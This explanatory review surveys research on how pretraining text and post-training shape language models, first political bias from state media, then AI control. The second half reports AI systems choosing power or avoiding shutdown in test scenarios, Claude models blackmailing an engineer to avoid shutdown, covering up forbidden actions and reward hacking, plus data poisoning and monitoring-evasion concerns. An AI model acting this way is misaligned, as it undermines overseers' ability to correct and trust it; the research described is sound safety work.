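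The companies had retired these models by the time *Nature* published the paper, so the team repeated the test on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Model Audit* describes 828 questions about six countries, their leaders and their institutions. All nine models were more favourable to China when they answered in Chinese. The team left out questions that a model had refused in either language, which removed more than a fifth of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

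DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had one of the smaller gaps between languages, with the Chinese answer more favourable to China 59 percent of the time. The gap was small because its English answers also praised China's political system. In a separate comparison between models, it was the most favourable to China in both languages. The gap between languages is therefore a poor measure of how favourable a model is overall.

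Training on state media would produce a gap between languages, but other causes could too. A developer's Chinese post-training examples may differ from its English ones. A model may also infer that someone writing in Chinese lives in China and tailor its answer to what is acceptable there.

There is evidence that models' refusals also vary with a country's speech laws. Osmonbekov describes a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, which asked ten models for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of requests about freer ones, although the testers were in Australia, where those restrictions don't apply. When Gemini 3 Pro declined to make protest flyers about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned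 criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. The model was applying a fact about the law rather than repeating a newspaper's praise. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so models can have information about such laws without enforcing them.

### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries where at least 70 percent of the main language's speakers live. This excludes languages such as Spanish, in which a model can learn about one country's government from newspapers in twenty others. For each country, the team asked four models about its leaders and institutions in the local language and in English, then compared the answers with the country's World Press Freedom Index score.

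Models gave the more favourable answer in the local language more often in countries with less press freedom. In countries with a free press, the language made little difference, and in some the local-language answers were slightly less favourable. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the pattern held when the team repeated the study with newer models.

This makes it less likely that the Chinese result reflects some peculiarity of Chinese or of how companies treat China. But countries without a free press also tend to differ from freer ones in wealth and in how much text they put online. Models handle languages with little text less well and may give bland, polite answers in them, which a judge could read as favourable. The study is observational, so it can't rule this out.

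The researchers say in Good Authority that no single study proves their claim but that together the studies make a strong case. That seems fair. The searches of CulturaX and of what the models had memorized show that the text was available and that companies probably trained on it. The Llama 2 experiment shows that such text can have the claimed effect. The audits found the expected pattern in commercial models, but confirming the cause would require an experiment on those models that only their developers could run.

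### Why state media is easy to collect

Governments can influence a corpus through censorship. When a country forbids criticism of its leaders, critical articles either go unwritten or appear abroad in smaller numbers, and crawlers and filters cannot recover the unwritten ones. The researchers think this effect may be inadvertent, since censors were trying to control citizens long before anyone trained models on the web.

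Governments also spread many copies of the text they approve of. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes how the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts until it seems part of the general conversation. Deduplication misses an article that a newspaper has reprinted with a new headline and two paragraphs cut, so many copies of the same wording can remain in a corpus.

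State media is also usually free to read, because its owners want an audience more than subscribers. Independent newspapers need income, so many charge readers or refuse AI crawlers. A developer who collects whatever is free and open will therefore tend to get more of the official account in the countries where that account is least reliable.

Censorship and repetition, not refusals of AI crawlers, produced the imbalance among the Chinese documents in CulturaX. The crawls behind that corpus date from before sites began to refuse in large numbers. Later refusals could worsen the imbalance in newer corpora, but Waight and colleagues did not test this.

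Corpora of permitted text rely heavily on government documents. In a democracy, these include opposition speeches and court rulings against ministers, so they record a good deal of disagreement with the government. Official documents from a one-party state contain much less of it. Both kinds are equally easy to use under an open licence, so a corpus builder who checks only the licence won't notice the difference.

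Deleting state media from training data would be a crude remedy, because official sites are often the best source for a country's laws and statistics, and a list of banned domains would miss articles reposted on other sites. Giving more weight to independent reporting in the same language would help where enough of it exists. For a small language under strict censorship there may be almost none, and the model would have to learn from reporting in other languages.

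Governments may have influenced language models by accident, and they now have a reason to do it deliberately. The researchers quoted in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) have found no evidence that governments tried to influence models in the past, but expect them to try. They warn that influence over models may encourage political actors to shape what is freely available online. Hendrix also cites McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, who believes this has begun. Sadeghi wrote in 2025 that state-backed outlets were imitating legitimate media, often mainly to get false claims into AI models.

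### What post-training changes

Other researchers trace a model's stances to post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly recorded the answers of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models during post-training. They asked 550 questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, across 11 subjects and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

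Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The team used two popular collections of examples, neither designed to teach political opinions. WildChat contains real conversations with chatbots, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by a language model. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share was close to its peak after only 9 percent of the training steps. Training on Alpaca barely changed the share of neutral answers but raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

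The models had learned to answer as their training examples did. About 72 percent of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral, and 67 percent of the Alpaca answers were supportive. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, so OpenAI's earlier decisions about how a chatbot should discuss politics influenced other developers' models through a free dataset.

In the next stage, preference optimization, a model learns from pairs of answers, one of which people or an automatic judge preferred. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that with standard datasets this stage changes stances very little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same side and differ in style. Yet with those datasets, one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca had changed stances on immigration. When the team built pairs that took opposite sides, one method raised supportive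 answers on immigration by 53 points and another left them almost unchanged.

The experiments in *Value Drifts* are also controlled. Each base model ended up with different stances after different post-training, so pretraining can't have fixed the outcome. But *Value Drifts* did not vary the pretraining corpus, and leaves its influence to future work. It therefore establishes that post-training can change a model's stances, which is compatible with the Llama 2 experiment's finding that pretraining can change them too.

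The two studies also measure different things. Bhatia and colleagues recorded which side a model takes when someone asks for its view in English. Much of the change they found was a move toward neutral answers, which may reflect a change in how the model responds more than in what it has learned about immigration. Waight and colleagues measured a difference between languages within one model. A developer could train a model to be cautious about politics in general and leave that difference in place, especially if most of the training examples are in English. All the commercial models in the audits had been through extensive post-training and still showed the gap.

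DeepSeek V4 Pro praises China's political system in English. Its developer's choices in post-training or corpus selection are a more likely cause than the English-language web, since American models trained on that web describe the system differently.

Two papers disagree about why models' political stances differ between languages. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and found that changing the language of the question shifted their stances more than any other technique it tried. The paper suggests that some of the bias therefore comes from pretraining. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) argues that geopolitical bias, such as favoring one country in a conflict, enters during post-training and that the language of the question only amplifies it.

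The language effect doesn't show whether pretraining or post-training matters more, because both web pages and post-training examples differ between languages. On present evidence, pretraining probably matters most where post-training examples are scarce, such as questions about Turkmenistan's government in Turkmen, and post-training matters most on subjects that developers watch closely, such as immigration or abortion in English.

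In a better experiment, researchers would pretrain two models on corpora that differ only in how much state media they contain, post-train each in two different ways, and question the four resulting models in several languages. If the state media still affected the answers after both kinds of post-training, its influence would be lasting. None of these teams ran that experiment for politics, although others have run a similar one on models' conduct as AI assistants.

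## How corpora affect the control of models, 2023 to 2026

Crawlers collect novels about machines that turn on their makers, as well as safety researchers' detailed descriptions of how a model might deceive the people testing it. A model that has learned to predict such writing might behave like the AIs in it when told that it is an AI. Tice and colleagues tested this with four models.

### Four models with different text about AI

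Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens, most of them from DataComp-LM's web pages. The team varied only the text about AI:

- The ordinary model got the web pages as they were.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, along with unfriendly mentions of other intelligent non-humans. This took out 9.3 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, and the team filled the gap by repeating other pages.
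- The third model got the ordinary pages plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs behave badly.
- The fourth got the ordinary pages plus the same amount of text in which AIs behave well.

Language models wrote the nearly 15 million added documents in forms such as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. Each document also explained why the AI had rejected the other course of action.

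The team then tested the models on its two-choice scenarios, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written from books, articles and podcasts about AI safety. In every scenario, the bad action gave the AI something useful for almost any goal, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down. The added documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios. The team held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents had not described. It asked every question in eight formats, with the answers in both orders, since small models often choose an option because of its position.

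| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices in covered scenarios | Bad choices in held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

On average, the ordinary model chose the good action over misconduct only slightly more often than the 50 percent expected by chance. Removing discussion of AI from the training data strengthened this tendency, which is evidence that text included by default had weakened it.

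The stories of bad AIs had no effect on the held-back scenarios, but the stories of good AIs worked almost as well there as on the covered ones. This may be because the web already has many depictions of bad AIs and few of good ones, so adding more bad ones changes little. In many of the good stories, the AI considers the harmful option before turning it down. The filtered corpus lacked such examples, and the model trained on it had seen hardly any AI in a high-stakes situation. Combining the filter with the good stories gave about the same result as using the good stories alone.

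### What survived post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When also given a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, while the model trained on the good stories chose it 9 percent of the time.

After post-training, the model trained on the bad stories unexpectedly behaved better than the ordinary model, with or without the standing instruction, though still worse than the model trained on the good stories. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad conduct may make that conduct easier to target in post-training. Timing seems to matter, because bad stories added only near the end of pretraining left a lasting increase in bad choices.

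Post-training made the model trained on the good stories slightly worse. The team attributes this to a mismatch between the safety examples, which mostly taught models to refuse dangerous or abusive requests, and the scenarios, which were about deception and power. The ordinary model's 34 percent is therefore a poor guide to the result a commercial developer would get. Examples aimed at deception might have closed much of the gap.

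A developer can add the good stories to a finished base model. The team trained one on another billion tokens, half of them good stories. After post-training, this model chose badly in 15.2 percent of cases, compared with 13.2 percent for a model that had received such stories throughout. The average score on seven standard tests of ability fell from 49 percent to 45 percent with stories throughout and to 47 percent with stories at the end. Tice and colleagues call this loss minimal, but that understates it for the model with stories throughout, whose score on easy science questions fell from 85 to 74. Some of the drop may be chance, because the team had the resources to train each model only once.

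The results come from multiple-choice questions, and the last stage of pretraining included a billion tokens of such questions to teach the models the format. Picking the decent one of two written options is much easier than noticing, halfway through a long task with real tools, that there is a decision to make. The models may also have learned to recognise the option that sounds like the AI in the stories. The held-back scenarios only partly rule this out, since they came from the same question writer and had the same structure.

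Models of this size can't carry out the long tasks needed to settle the question, and their post-training left out the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that is now common. In a harder test, the good stories also gave no protection against the general bad behavior that can result from training a model on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

The ordinary model in these experiments was originally the comparison model in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of a different kind of control. A company that releases a model for download can't stop people from training it further, and that training usually removes safeguards added in post-training within a few hundred steps (each step adjusts the parameters once). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues investigated whether a model would be safer if it had never learned the dangerous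 material. They worked with biology that experts use as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to weapons.

Their filter began with a list of specialist terms that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Roughly 92 percent of the web pages contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in without further checks. The strict version deleted the rest. A milder version, which the team used only for the last stage of pretraining, passed them to a classifier that kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

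The standard test of this knowledge made ignorance hard to measure, because always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent right. The team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which a model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. Their scores on common sense, reading comprehension and subjects outside biology held up.

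The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, but the models' scores stayed low. The best post-training safeguard in the comparison, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, failed much sooner. It failed even when the further training used unrelated Wikipedia articles.

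O'Brien and colleagues concede that ten thousand steps of retraining is not a lot for someone determined. They think assembling suitable text would be harder, and note that the test and its documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. The filter also can't stop a model from using a fact it never learned if someone supplies the paper containing it. The scrambling safeguard helps with this, so the two methods work better together, but none of the team's defences withstood retraining and supplied papers at once.

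### Adding toxic text

Filtering looks much less attractive for abusive language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained a series of one-billion-parameter models on C4, a corpus Google had cleaned with a word blocklist. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to a quarter of the total.

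Their explanation starts from how models store concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal numbers, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so directions have to overlap. The team measures the overlap for concept i as

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and became less so as the team added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in a corpus, pushing a model away from it will probably also push the model away from unrelated things.

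In the team's main treatment, called steering, a program shifts some of the model's internal numbers away from the direction associated with toxicity while the model writes. The table compares a model trained only on C4 with one whose corpus was 10 percent 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Treatment | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
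|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it. With weak steering, it became less toxic than the other model did with strong steering, and its predictions suffered much less. Strong steering brought its toxicity close to zero but raised its loss to 3.23, which means that it gave the correct next token only about half the probability it had before. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the training data.

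Few commercial developers are known to rely on steering, so the results with ordinary post-training are more relevant. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the C4 model scored 38.9 for toxicity and the model with 4chan data scored 27.5. After training on example answers alone, the scores were close, at 39.3 and 37.6. The advantage of including 4chan data therefore depends a good deal on the post-training method. The models also had only one billion parameters and about 20 billion tokens of C4 training data, far less than a modern assistant.

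### When to remove text and when to keep it

To explain this apparent conflict, O'Brien and colleagues proposed that filtering affects knowledge and tendencies differently. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, and a model can't reconstruct them from the rest of the web. Toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge, so a model trained without 4chan can still put together an insult from ordinary words, and it may be worse at recognizing what makes the insult offensive. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis by filtering both kinds of text from the same corpus.

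The experiments on AI stories mostly fit this pattern. Deceiving overseers is a tendency, and removing discussion of AI helped only moderately, while adding examples of good conduct helped a lot. Tice and colleagues make an exception for detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. These accounts are closer to knowledge, since they could help a model work out when someone is watching, so removing them may be sensible.

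The choice between exposure and removal also depends on who will run the model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can leave the steering on, but anyone who downloads a model can turn it off and will then have the more toxic of the two models. Knowledge left out of training stays missing from every copy unless someone makes the effort to add it back. Exposure is therefore probably the better choice for a model its developer still controls, and removal for one it gives away.

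A corpus can include bad text along with commentary on it, which the 4chan posts lacked. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used text that pairs an unsafe draft answer with a critique or a safer revision. They trained copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model on different text for the last 500 million tokens before post-training. After further training on example conversations, the copy given the safety text and the copy given ordinary web text scored within about a point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability.

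The two copies seemed interchangeable until the next stage, which trained them on general-purpose pairs of better and worse answers. Both then became less likely to refuse harmful requests, but refusals fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on web text and by 24.0 in the copy trained on safety text. The safety text gave this protection only when it came last, and prose about principles and values gave little or none.

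The effect nearly disappeared when the 500 million tokens followed a much longer run of pretraining, so their share of training matters. In the main experiment, that share was about 1 percent. Olmo 3's final stage of 100 billion tokens is about 1.7 percent the size of its main stage, which suggests the effect could occur in real training, although Lu and colleagues tested only small models.

### Pages that someone plants

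Anyone can publish a web page, and a crawler can't detect the author's motive. Someone who wants to change how models behave can therefore write a page for the training corpus and hope it is included.

The stories of bad AIs give a rough idea of what a very large attempt at general corruption would achieve. They made up 1 percent of everything the model trained on, yet they raised the rate of bad choices by six points, and only in the situations they described. Post-training reversed the effect, and Tice and colleagues call the harm modest. An outsider would find such an attempt harder than they did, because 1 percent of a ten-trillion-token corpus is 100 billion tokens, and the pages would have to attract links, survive deduplication and score well on a quality filter.

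Even people who control the whole training run can fail to plant false beliefs in a model. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to rewrite their biology documents with errors, then added the results to the last stage of pretraining to further reduce the filtered models' knowledge. This barely helped, and further training on these documents often raised the models' scores on the real questions. The team suspects that the text familiarised the models with the subject without giving them a coherent set of false beliefs.

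These results are less reassuring about narrower attempts to influence a model. Few other pages discuss an obscure company or a small country, so teaching a model a false claim about one should take far less text than changing the model's whole character, as the state media experiments also suggest. Tice and colleagues leave open whether some fixed quantity of text would be enough to influence a model's conduct regardless of corpus size. If so, larger corpora would not protect against such influence.

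Quality filters may even help someone who carefully plants false text in a training corpus. The filters do not check facts, and developers often save the highest-scoring pages for the end of pretraining, when text seems to have the most influence. A sensible precaution would be to restrict that final stage to sources whose origin the developer knows, which is feasible for a hundred billion tokens but not for ten trillion.

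### How far later training can correct a model

Even after post-training, Anthropic's commercial Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally encouraged this. They concluded that it happened mainly because nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chat, while the test gave the model tools and a job to do. They think Claude treated the prompt in that unfamiliar setting as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do.

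In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. This fits this account well, since it means the safety training was partly tied to the character called Claude. The rest of the evidence is indirect, because the team did not pretrain a second Claude without the science fiction. Further training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them about blackmail, reduced the misconduct. That result shows that the inherited tendency can be changed, but it does not establish where the tendency came from.

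The obvious correction was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI declining temptations much like those in the test. About 10,000 such examples reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also had the AI explain its ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this text it fell to about 1 percent. Conversations in which Claude advises a user on the user's own dilemma did equally well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million.

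The advice also improved conduct in a broader audit, which matters more than the score on the original test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. A developer that trains a model on its own test can therefore stop seeing a problem that remains.

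Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on more stories of good AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate experiment with a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts. These documents resemble web pages rather than conversations, so Anthropic was partly correcting what a model learned in pretraining with more pretraining, on text the company had written for the purpose.

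The effects of such training don't always last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small Llama model on 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77 percent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40 percent for a version trained on questions and answers. The comparison is uneven because the documents supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The whole advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary examples unrelated to animals. The effect of Anthropic's documents may have survived because its reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless conduct.

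When researchers can measure a fault, post-training is often enough to reduce it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise post-training methods against ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around the rules. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, public tests were already available for all ten faults.

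Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, likewise found that models made to misbehave by narrow training recovered after training on good examples of almost any kind. The models had learned this misbehavior recently, in post-training, so the finding is weak evidence about habits learned in pretraining. In their one pretraining experiment, which used a tiny model and an artificial language, more bad examples in the corpus made later misbehavior spread more widely, but they report this only for a hard task.

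Faults that nobody has a test for are harder to deal with. Claude Opus 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's scenarios, yet Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other systems have since attacked real people and computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The corpus may not be the cause, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns a good score. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not prevent that.

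Finding the cause of such incidents is now one of the main jobs of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models. It is also getting harder to tell from a model's writing whether a correction has worked. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team is therefore developing ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

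### What depends on websites and what on the developer

Websites affect what text about AI goes into a model's pretraining data by default when they allow or refuse crawlers. If newspapers refuse while fiction sites and forums stay open, more of the corpus's text about AI will come from stories and arguments and less from reporting. Nobody has measured whether this makes models behave worse. The Swiss comparison of corpora with and without refused pages would be a good basis for a test, if someone trained large enough models on both and ran them through the scenarios that Tice and colleagues wrote.

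An author's consent to share a text is a poor guide to whether it contains dangerous knowledge. Many of the biology papers that a developer might want to remove are open access, and their authors wanted them to circulate. A corpus of openly licensed text would therefore need the same filter as any other. The developer alone decides whether to filter and whether to keep some abusive text, which existing archives can supply.

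The most effective measures in these experiments are generating stories about good AIs, choosing what comes last in pretraining and writing post-training examples. Developers can do all three without a web crawler, but they depend on other models for much of the text. Tice and colleagues used models from Ai2, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Google, among others, to write their stories.

Independent researchers depend on open crawls much more than AI companies do. The experiments by Tice, O'Brien, Li and their colleagues all used corpora made from Common Crawl. A large company can repeat such experiments on its own data and keep the results private. If websites' refusals to be crawled shrink the open corpora or make them less like the commercial ones, independent researchers will find it harder to check companies' claims about why their models behave as they do.
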